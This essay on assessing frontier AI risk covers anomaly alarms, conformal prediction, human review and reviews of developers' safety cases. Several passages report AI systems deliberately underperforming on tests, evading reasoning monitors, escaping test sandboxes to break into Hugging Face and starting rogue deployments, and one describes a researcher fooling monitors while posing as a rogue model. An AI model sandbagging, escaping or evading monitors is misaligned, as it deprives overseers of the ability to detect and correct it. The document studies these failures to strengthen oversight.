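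A simpler check is whether each variable is within its past range. It would catch the earlier example of a model that copies itself to another server, a behavior the fitted rule ignores, but only if the testers kept a column for that behavior in their data.

Measuring a new model's distance from the past average has two practical problems. It requires more past models than tests, so eight models allow at most seven tests. Leading models also tend to beat their predecessors on many tests at once, so an alarm based on this distance would go off at almost every release.

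Measuring each score against its trend avoids the second problem, because steady progress then counts as normal. Claude Mythos Preview stood out on this check. The check misses a model whose scores stay on trend while their meaning changes, as in the earlier biology exam example.

An analyst might also train a classifier to recognise exceptional cases from large past errors. Doku tried this on film ratings in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026). On the training data, the classifier ranked an exceptional case above an ordinary one 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure fell to 61% or 62% on three test sets that differed from the training data, because what made a case exceptional had changed too.

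Disagreement between differently built rules is another warning sign. Suppose past models with time horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours had risk scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8. One rule adds two points for each doubling of the horizon, and another averages the scores of the two most similar past models. For a model with a 6-hour horizon, they give 7.2 and 7. For a model with a 64-hour horizon, they give 14 and 7, which shows that the past data no longer determine the score. But a new behaviour won't make the rules disagree if none of them has an input for it, and adding more rules with the same inputs won't change that.

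Doku's results suggest that disagreement helps only partly. A system that abstains when its confidence is low should become more accurate as it abstains more often. On film ratings split by date, a confidence signal based on the amount of past data broke this pattern three times, no better than abstaining at random. Signals based on disagreement or on how recent the data were broke it once or twice. The preprint, by a single researcher, covers recommendations and similar ranking systems, so it points to a plausible weakness in safety alarms but does not measure it.

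### A model whose scores look ordinary

All these checks use recorded scores, which a model can keep unremarkable by deliberately underperforming. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when OpenAI told the model to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A distance check might detect this if the model's scores in related subjects stayed high, but if it underperformed on those too, it would look like a weaker model.

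The remaining check is to read the model's transcripts without a fixed list of things to look for. An AI reviewer can report anything that would surprise the developer, including behaviour that no variable in the data records. A statement from a conference in Singapore (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists fast, broad screening for unknown risks before release as a research priority, which suggests that nobody yet has a dependable method.

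OpenAI does something similar during training and internal use. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity, reviewer models examine its reasoning and actions, and investigating agents read the full transcript and decide whether to alert a person. OpenAI replayed records of a July incident in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in.

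OpenAI had expanded the system after that incident, so the replay favours the system. A September incident is better evidence. A model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But OpenAI already knew to look for sandbox escapes, and neither case shows how often the reviewers miss something that nobody has described to them.

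Transcripts are also less useful if the model doesn't write down what it is doing. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform and avoid detection, a monitor that read only its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly 100% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A production monitor that read the full transcripts caught almost none from either model. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that underperformed covertly. These tests show that Astra can underperform covertly when told to, but not whether it is inclined to.

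The UK AI Security Institute estimated the length of mathematics problem that a model can solve half the time without written reasoning. The estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. This ability, which grew more than eightfold between the two models, weakens the check that assessors would most need for a new behaviour.

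Monitoring a model's actions as well as its reasoning restores some of the protection. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted target and told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Some successful attacks then contained no written reasoning, but a monitor that also saw the model's actions caught every one. Monitoring actions helps less on a multiple-choice test, because the record contains no commands, only an answer, and a wrong answer looks the same whether or not it was deliberate.

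### Conformal prediction

The checks so far produce warnings without a stated error rate. *Conformal prediction* attaches one. It takes any fitted rule and puts an interval around its prediction, using the rule's errors on past cases that had no part in the fit:

1. Fit the rule on some past models.
2. Apply it to n other past models, the calibration set, and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
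4. For coverage of 1 − α, take the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and add it to and subtract it from the new prediction.

Suppose the errors on eight calibration models are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4 and 2.0 points. For 75% coverage, the interval uses the seventh-smallest error, because (8 + 1) × 0.75 is 6.75, which rounds up to 7. That error is 1.4, so the interval is the prediction plus or minus 1.4 points.

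The method assumes that the old and new cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally probable. It doesn't assume a straight line or a bell curve. Exchangeability makes the new model's error equally likely to take any of the nine places in the ranking. It has a one-in-nine chance of being the largest, so an interval that reaches to the largest past error will contain the new result 8/9 of the time, or 88.9%.

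Eight models can't support a figure higher than 8/9, or about 89%, because the general limit for a finite interval is n/(n + 1). To be surer, the analyst would have to extend the interval beyond the largest error, and the data don't show how far. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) explains that the method returns an infinite interval when α is below 1/(n + 1), which is valid but useless.

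| Coverage required | Calibration models needed |
|---|---|
| 88.9% | 8 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 999 |

These models are in addition to the ones the analyst used to fit the rule. A developer that has eight models and fits the rule on five has three left, which allow 75%.

The same limit applies to alarms. An analyst could flag any new model whose error is larger than that of every earlier model. With eight calibration models, this alarm would flag an ordinary new model one time in nine, and lowering the false-alarm rate to 5% would require nineteen calibration models.

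*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out that the stated coverage is also an average over all the calibration sets the analyst might have had, so the interval from any one set may be too narrow. If the interval extends to the largest of n errors, the probability that its true coverage is below c is cⁿ, by Pasche and colleagues' formula. With eight models, an interval with nominal coverage of 88.9% has a 17% chance of covering less than 80% of new cases. With nineteen models, the chance of coverage below 80% is 1.4%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) finds that actual coverage varies considerably even with 100 calibration cases.

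An interval fitted only on models without capability jumps can contain the next result less often than its stated coverage. Suppose one release in five makes a jump large enough to put it outside any interval based on ordinary models. If jumps have always been equally likely, old and new models are still exchangeable, and an interval based on eight earlier models has an average coverage of 8/9, or 88.9%. But that average includes histories with a jump in them, which produce much wider intervals. After eight models that happened not to jump, the interval contains the next result only 0.8 × 8/9 of the time, or 71%.

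If a new training method makes the latest model different in kind from the earlier ones, the models are not exchangeable. The latest model's error is no longer equally likely to take each rank among the models' errors, and it may be almost certain to be the largest, so coverage figures calculated from the earlier models don't apply to it.

### Repairs for data that have shifted

*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) surveys repairs for when new cases are not exchangeable with past ones. They include weighting past cases by their relevance to the new one, planning for the worst of a range of possible shifts, and methods for time series. But Correia and Louizos (2025) observe in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* that exchangeability is hard to verify and that most repairs require knowing in advance what kind of shift to expect.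 Weighting, for instance, relies on past cases that resemble the new one, and there may be none if a model is more capable than all its predecessors.

Correia and Louizos use new cases whose outcomes are still unknown to estimate how much coverage has been lost. A hospital with a new scanner could do this with thousands of unlabelled images. A safety assessor has thousands of transcripts but only one new model, so the approach might help to recalibrate a transcript monitor but would help little with a verdict on the whole model.

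Other methods set a limit on the shift. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, derive a minimum coverage that depends on how far the data have moved. Their method recovered some of the lost coverage on three image-recognition datasets by giving larger sets of possible answers. A release decision may have only two possible answers, "safe" and "unsafe", so a set that contains both gives no verdict.

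Pasche and colleagues address the sample-size limit by fitting a curve to the largest past errors and extending it beyond the data, which gives finite intervals at high confidence. They apply this to flood forecasting, where a river can have many years of daily measurements, but eight models would supply perhaps two or three large errors. The curve also describes only how extreme ordinary errors can get, so it doesn't cover a model that comes from a different process.

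### The cost of a missed danger and the cost of review

An integrator that can't give a reliable verdict can abstain. In *learning to defer*, researchers train software to decide which cases to keep and which to pass to a person or a stronger model. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) describes *abstention* as the simplest version, with a single expert and a fixed penalty for each case. Training such a system takes many past cases that both the software and the expert answered, and few exist for frontier models. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) notes that simpler rules, which defer whenever a confidence score is low, can fail when the data shift.

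Doku explains why they fail. Deferring the cases with the least data works well when the software's uncertainty comes from having few observations. But if the world has changed, the software can have plenty of data that no longer apply. This is the situation with a new AI model that has a complete set of benchmark scores, so the amount of evidence is a poor guide to when to hand over to people.

The decision itself is a comparison of costs. Let p be the probability that a "safe" verdict is wrong, r the share of such errors that reviewers would catch, M the cost of a missed danger and R the cost of a review, including delay and the chance of wrongly holding back a safe model. Handing over is worthwhile if

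p × r × M > R

Suppose a review costs $1 million, reviewers catch half the errors, and a missed danger costs $1 billion. A review then pays for itself if p, the chance that a "safe" verdict is wrong, is above 0.2%. If the rule's "safe" verdicts are normally wrong 0.1% of the time, a review saves $0.5 million on average, which is less than it costs. If one of the checks raises an alarm that is ten times as probable when the verdict is wrong, p rises to about 1% and the average saving to about $5 million. The share of errors that reviewers catch, r, depends on how well people judge unfamiliar models. If it were close to zero, handing over would achieve almost nothing.

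The balance changes for the harms that safety frameworks cover. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For $200 billion in damage, the break-even value of p is one in 100,000. Even a flawless record on twenty earlier models can't rule out a failure rate thousands of times higher, so no record of past models could justify skipping the review. When a model could plausibly do that much damage, people should review the evidence whether or not an alarm goes off.

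### Acting as if a threshold were crossed

A developer can also reverse the burden of proof by adding safeguards unless the evidence shows that a model hasn't crossed a threshold, rather than waiting for evidence that it has. Even an infinite interval is then useful in practice, because it has no upper limit and so always includes the threshold, which means the developer adds the safeguards.

OpenAI's framework partly works this way. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. The results go to a group of company leaders, who can decide whether the model has reached that level or ask for deeper work, such as expert attacks and laboratory studies. OpenAI starts preparing safeguards as soon as a model seems likely to reach the level, before any formal decision.

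On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models no higher than High. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent, including in training.

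The monitoring follows the same principle on a smaller scale. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

OpenAI confirmed the rating 25 days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of writing exploits for known flaws. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent ones, and during that test Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. Astra could score no higher on the original benchmark, so the decisive evidence came from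 the new test and the expert-led trials. If OpenAI had waited for that evidence before acting, some work on Astra would have continued under weaker controls, although the Hugging Face incident had already led the company to tighten security.

OpenAI was similarly cautious about biology. Astra scored 63% on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, below the indicative threshold of 80%, but it had refused many questions. Counting every refusal as correct raised the score to 90%. With three of four such tests above their thresholds, OpenAI treated the model as High in biology. OpenAI also noted that two of the tests may have become too easy and that laboratory studies might change the conclusion, so the precaution may prove unnecessary.

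A precautionary rule still requires someone to have defined the threshold and to have a clear idea of what to do when a model reaches it. OpenAI had defined a threshold for hacking, but it worked out much of its response afterwards. Its 2025 framework called for it to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August the company paused the work that fell short of its new controls and continued the rest. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company was rewriting the framework at the time.

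Caution also has drawbacks. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and warned that the extra checks would sometimes stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an evidence dilemma, in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting for proof can leave society exposed.

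OpenAI has since made the approach more routine. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) states that models need a safety review before each new stage of development and that the company has held back GPT-6.1 Astra. By then, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI had rated a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical and limited it to vetted customers. A rule for models at that level would be fitted to two cases.

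### Whether every frontier model would end up with people

Alarms sensitive enough to catch a new kind of model may go off for every frontier model. They would then not show which models are unusual, and automation would seem to save people no work. For example, if an integrator runs twenty independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, 64% of ordinary models will set off at least one.

This is tolerable for release decisions, because each developer releases only a few frontier models a year and the cost comparison favours human review of all of them anyway. People at Anthropic already make the final judgement, and under OpenAI's framework, the test results for every covered model go to its leadership group. Software can still save reviewers much of the labour. If each alarm relates to a particular part of the evidence, reviewers can start with what has changed. OpenAI rated Astra separately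 in each field, and found it below even the High level in AI self-improvement. A fitted rule could also handle minor updates that set off no alarms.

The objection is stronger for transcript monitoring, where alerts can arrive in large numbers and people tire. Suppose a moderately sensitive monitor flags 60% of real problems and an attentive reviewer recognises 80% of those, so together they catch 48%. A more sensitive monitor flags 90%, but so many of its alerts are false that the reviewer recognises only half of the real ones, and together they catch 45%. Developers can find the right setting only if they know the false-alarm rate. They have to measure it on models that lack the behaviour, as Howe did with networks that could not learn to copy.

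Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, propose adjusting for tired or biased reviewers. Their system passes cases to an expert based on how often that expert has been right recently. They tested it on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate-speech detection, where someone can soon check whether the expert was right. Safety reviewers may wait months to find out whether they were right to clear a model, and they may never learn whether a model they held back would have done any harm.

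## Whether people combine the evidence better when a model is new

Having people judge the evidence on an unusual model is worthwhile only if they catch errors that the fitted rule misses. Psychologists have compared experts with simple formulas since the 1950s, and the experts have mostly done worse. A person can notice something a formula has no input for, but the experts did worse partly because they often mistakenly thought they had.

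### Broken legs

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which professionals and formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as success at college, parole violations and recovery from mental illness. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. Meehl also gave the best-known argument for professional judgment. If a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, someone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Broken legs are too rare to appear in the data, so the formula doesn't account for them.

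The first model to copy itself to another server would be a broken leg in this sense, because the fitted rule gives copying zero weight and any reviewer can see that it matters. But the observer in Meehl's example already knows from everyday experience how a broken leg affects a person's plans. Reviewers know much less about a behaviour such as evaluation awareness, which made some models act better in tests and others worse. They can see that it is unusual without knowing whether it should make their verdict more or less favourable.

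Professionals also tend to find too many exceptions to a formula. In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported that clinicians who could overrule a formula usually did worse than if they had always accepted its answer. If a formula is right 90% of the time, overruling it for a given reason improves accuracy only if that reason is more than nine times as common among the formula's errors as among its right answers. Unlike a broken leg, vague unease about a model's transcripts probably doesn't meet that condition.

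If the formula is less accurate on new models, a reviewer needs weaker grounds to overrule it. If it is right only 60% of the time, for example, the reason for overruling it needs to be only 1.5 times as common among its errors as among its correct verdicts. The grounds needed also depend on how harmful each kind of error is. If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as holding back a safe one, a reviewer should overrule a "safe" verdict whenever the chance that it is wrong exceeds about 1%, but should overrule an "unsafe" verdict only when about 99% sure that it is wrong. Overruling too many "safe" verdicts is therefore much less harmful than overruling too many "unsafe" ones.

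The largest comparison of experts and formulas is a meta-analysis that William Grove and colleagues published in 2000, covering 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the clinicians in 6% to 16%, with the rest roughly level. More experienced clinicians had no advantage. Clinicians did worse relative to the formulas when the evidence included an interview. That is a reason for some doubt about Anthropic's verdict on Claude Mythos Preview, which drew heavily on conversations with staff, but the comparison is loose because a patient's interview and an engineer's report are different kinds of evidence.

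These 136 studies mostly tested formulas on cases like the ones used to fit them. A formula that beats doctors on next year's patients may still fail on a patient with a new disease. The studies are therefore good evidence that people combine familiar evidence badly, but weak evidence that a formula will work on a model unlike earlier ones. If the formula fails on such a model, people won't necessarily do better, because a new case doesn't make them more consistent or less inclined to make exceptions.

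### Crude weights and quick feedback

Some of the formulas' advantage doesn't come from fitting. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) showed that formulas with crude weights could also beat experts. In one example, judges predicted students' grades from a set of test scores and ratings, and their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Putting the predictors on a common scale and adding them up gave 0.60, slightly better than the 0.57 from fitted weights applied to new students. A sum weighs the evidence the same way in every case, which people don't do, and equal weights can't overfit a small sample.

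Equal weights are attractive for AI safety, where Vaccaro and colleagues could find only nine uplift ratios to fit a regression. An assessor with eight test results could put them on one scale, turn each so that a higher number means more danger, and add them up without estimating anything from earlier models. But the assessor still has to get each direction right. If a model recognises a test, a clean result may be weak evidence of danger, and a rule with equal weights would still count it as evidence of safety. Dawes had people choose the variables and their directions, which he thought they were good at, and used the formula only to add them up. When a behaviour is new, choosing the variables and their directions becomes the hard part.

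*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, 2009) gives two conditions for trusting experts' intuition. The situation must contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Experienced fire commanders often meet both conditions, while people who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts don't. Experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right.

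Someone judging the risk of an AI catastrophe has had no such practice. Major releases are few, and usually no harm follows, which is consistent with both a safe model and a dangerous one that hasn't yet done harm. People do get feedback on some parts of the assessment. A security specialist who tries out a model's exploits learns within minutes whether they work, and an engineer who uses a model every day learns which tasks it fails. Their reports on what they have tried deserve more trust than their opinions on whether the model could double the pace of research, because they have never been able to check their answers to that question.

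### Adjustments that helped

The best evidence for letting people correct a formula comes from a 2009 study by Robert Fildes and colleagues of more than 60,000 sales forecasts at four supply-chain companies. Software made each forecast, and planners could then change it. The changes improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Large changes tended to help, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Planners also wrongly raised forecasts more often than they wrongly lowered them, which suggests a bias towards optimism.

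A planner who makes a large change to a sales forecast probably knows something specific, such as a coming promotion, while small changes are more likely to be tinkering. If safety reviewers behave in the same way, a developer should welcome an override that rests on a named new fact and discourage slight adjustments to a risk estimate. The planners' optimism is also relevant, because people at a company that wants to release a model have a similar reason to hope for a particular answer. Planners, however, soon learn how much the company sold, so they can find out which of their changes were mistakes.

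Experts have not predicted jumps in AI well. Expert panels run by the Forecasting Research Institute forecast a score of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, but models reached 33%. This is one benchmark, and a fitted trend might have missed by as much. However, the panels' forecast was too low, as the trend lines were for Mythos Preview, so averaging expert forecasts with a fitted trend would not necessarily have cancelled the error.

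### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, which was then its threshold for stronger safeguards. The model had passed most of the automated tests meant to rule this out. On one set of research tasks it scored 0.612, just above the cutoff of 0.6. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The survey included people who were not heavy users, since heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate. However, lighter users know the model less well.

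Eleven of the 16 said the model probably couldn't replace an entry-level researcher in their field, even after three months of work on the software around it. Three said it probably could with that work, and two said it already could. Several of those five had given other answers inconsistent with this, such as that the model couldn't handle week-long tasks even with help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as none out of 16.

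METR later examined the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and reported that one of the five never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic had counted that person as a "no" because he or she "was clearly answering something different". The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%, so fifteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same result as fifteen who put it at one in a thousand. Staff also read in the survey that it was a main input to the decision, and the heading above the key question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".

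METR treated the selective follow-up as a minor fault. It found no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. Still, it is striking that the number of people who said the model could do the job fell from five to none. If no one had believed it could, and each person had a one-in-ten chance of misreading the question, the chance of five or more mistaken answers would be 1.7%. So either the question confused people much more often than that, or some of the five meant their first answer. If the question was that confusing, some of the eleven reassuring answers may also have been mistakes. Anthropic could have tested these explanations by questioning all 16 people again.

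METR also doubts that people can judge what AI does for their own work. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Its more recent survey of 349 technical workers, summarised in METR's *Featured Research*, found a median self-reported gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, though METR gives reasons to doubt its size. In Anthropic's survey, estimates of the productivity gain from Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%, perhaps partly because respondents had different jobs.

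Even so, the staff's answer was probably right. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it relied on its own test results and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Given only the evidence in Anthropic's risk report, METR would probably have disagreed. A fixed rule based on the automated tests would not have ruled out that the model had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic described the model as in a "gray zone". The company limited the harm a mistake could do by preparing a report on sabotage risks as though the model had crossed the threshold.

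The question had a flaw that no method of combining the answers could have fixed. METR pointed out that AI might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. Progress could then speed up enormously even if the model had not replaced a researcher.

### Gaps in DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. It argued that a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled people and a basic awareness of its own situation, and it used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

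*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) describes a review by six outsiders, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months in all. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the natural wish of those who wrote the safety case to confirm their own argument. They looked for incidents in which people had caused great harm without stealth, and found two. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both incidents, access to a sensitive system and a failure of the ordinary checks were enough to cause the harm.

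These examples cast serious doubt on DeepMind's premise, though both were accidents, and a model trying to do harm repeatedly would still have to avoid attention after the first time. Knight Capital's loss is also below $1 billion, the threshold the reviewers chose for severe financial harm because the safety case didn't define it. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by DeepMind staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, and they found no proof that the model hadn't deliberately underperformed in the tests.

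The reviewers thought the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on DeepMind's particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use. None of this shows that the model was dangerous. DeepMind had already listed some of the weaknesses, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to make a decision or had written it as research.

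The review does show that people can reject an argument's premise, as the reviewers did with the premise about stealth. An aggregation rule can't do this, because it only combines the numbers within the argument's existing structure. Given DeepMind's test results and the premise about stealth, a rule would have correctly calculated a low risk from a doubtful premise.

They were less successful when they tried to combine the evidence formally. Two of them considered the likelihood ratio of each result but decided not to publish numbers, because the estimates were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The exercise made them look at the evidence from more angles, but they did not find its output directly useful.

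### How METR reaches a verdict

In its 2026 reviews of Anthropic's reports, METR identified the claims that the argument depended on and graded each one separately. In the review of automated research, it assessed five claims, asking whether Anthropic had given enough information, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed. It called a fault critical only if the fault would probably change the report's main conclusion. Because METR didn't convert the grades into a score, it could endorse the conclusion about catastrophic risk while saying that the argument for it had significant faults.

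In a review of Anthropic's sabotage report for the same model, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It disagreed mainly about how much the alignment tests could detect. The model might have recognised the tests, and the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour that was found elsewhere, so METR suspected there was more to find. It added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

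Both reviews therefore rely partly on what happened after release. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and a dangerous model has a 50% chance of causing a visible incident in its first few weeks. If those weeks pass without an incident, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 5%. A developer can get this evidence only by releasing the model, so it can't support the decision to release. A trial with a small group of users would provide some of it at less risk.

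METR's most ambitious assessment covered February and March 2026. Four companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) sets out the three questions it asked about AI agents working inside these companies:

- What could the agents do? METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges (one was to hack METR's own systems) and companies' accounts of how they used agents.
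- Would they attempt something harmful? Here it relied largely on real incidents, and rated each by how far the agent had knowingly overstepped and how much it had done to hide this. It gave little weight to benchmarks of bad tendencies or to staged demonstrations.
- Could they succeed despite the company's safeguards? METR studied the monitoring systems and whether models could do hard tasks without writing down their reasoning.

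To answer the last question, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a rogue model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. If the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. Models at the time had to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, so METR concluded that they would find it very hard to do the same.

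METR's overall, qualitative verdict was that agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR also judged that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

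A verdict of this kind is harder to score than a probability, but its assumptions are easier to see when models change. This one depends on models needing to write down their reasoning, so that part had to be reassessed when tests found that GPT-6 Astra could solve much longer problems without doing so. A single risk score would not have shown that dependence. The July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face fits METR's warning, although it doesn't test the claim about hiding from an active investigation.

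METR prefers to assess a whole company at intervals rather than each model at release, and lists a second exercise for August to October 2026. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* now recommends studying whether a developer's training might suppress evidence of worse misalignment. This matters for the second question because a developer that trains away visible incidents may remove the evidence of misalignment but not the tendency toward it.

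### Who does the judging, and how fast

Most of the people who assess a new model work for the company that wants to sell it. At Anthropic in February, specialist teams tested Opus 4.6, a separate internal team criticised their findings, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive made the decision. Such a company also sets the thresholds and can change them. In one trial, experts used a model to write laboratory instructions for making a virus. Anthropic had earlier said that an average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors out of 18 would be an important sign of growing danger. For Opus 4.6 it lowered the figure to 1.8, which makes a warning less likely, and explained that the new figure better matched the difficulties of real laboratory work. Experts using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, more than either figure, so the change made no difference this time. The explanation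 may well be right, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a change like this is justified or just suits the company.

Outside reviewers reduce this problem but don't remove it. METR accepts no payment for its assessments but accepts free access to models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review of automated research but asked for no redactions.

Time is a more serious limit. METR began its official review of the February report on 6 March and published it on 8 May, a month after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover. The review of DeepMind's safety case came out in April 2026 and covered a model from 2025. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic was releasing models every month or two and giving outside testers only days. Careful human review can find faults in an argument that assessors may reuse for the next model, but at this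 pace it seldom finishes before the model under review is released.

### Reviewing an AI's draft

Developers can save time by having AI do more of the evaluation work. thezvi complains that most of the Opus 4.6 system card is "Claude evaluating Claude" with little human supervision. Anthropic acknowledged in the card that staff, under time pressure, had used the model to debug its own tests and analyse the results. It said a misaligned model could exploit this, but thought the risk was small for Opus 4.6. Using Claude also helped staff find problems. A Claude-based check of the test runs flagged that the model kept breaking the rules of one task, which staff had discovered with the previous model only by reading transcripts by hand.

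An honest draft can do harm too, because it affects what the reviewer thinks about. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) describes how this might happen when an engineer starts from an AI's list of hazards. The list influences what the engineer counts as a hazard. The engineer also spends perhaps 60% to 70% of the available time, by Siddique's estimate, checking the listed items instead of looking for others. An engineer who does find another hazard may doubt it because the AI didn't mention it. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also cut the time for review. Siddique argues that these effects multiply. If the first three each reduce the engineer's chance of finding a hazard the AI missed to three quarters of its usual level, together they reduce it to about 42% of the usual level.

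The table applies this to invented figures in which the AI is good at familiar hazards and poor at new ones.

| Way of working | Familiar hazards found | New hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 80% | 5% |
| Person alone | 60% | 30% |
| Person reviews the AI's draft | 85% | 17% |
| Both work separately, then combine their lists | 92% | 34% |

A person reviewing the draft finds many more of the familiar hazards than a person working alone, but only a little over half as many of the new ones. If 95% of hazards are familiar, the overall share found rises from about 59% to 82%, so a company that measured only the total would think the new arrangement was a clear success.

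Siddique offers a theory with estimated figures, and no one has measured these effects on AI safety assessors. Siddique does cite related evidence from a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI assistance made performance 19 percentage points worse on tasks outside the AI's abilities. The remedy also takes little effort to try, since reviewers can write down their own concerns before they open the draft and afterwards ask the AI what they missed.

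### Evidence that people can't follow

An independent reviewer may still not understand the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make mistakes that people don't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test of scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, and a reviewer could miss less obvious clues. Agents can also produce far more studies than anyone can read, and they may eventually rely on arguments that no person can follow, which would leave people approving work they don't understand.

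*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing whether decision-makers understand the safety case. A good safety case used to show that the people who wrote it understood the system, but an AI can now produce a coherent document that nobody at the company has really grasped. Decision-makers would have to explain the argument, reason with it, challenge it, predict what would follow from a change, and revise the argument in response to new evidence. They would also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.

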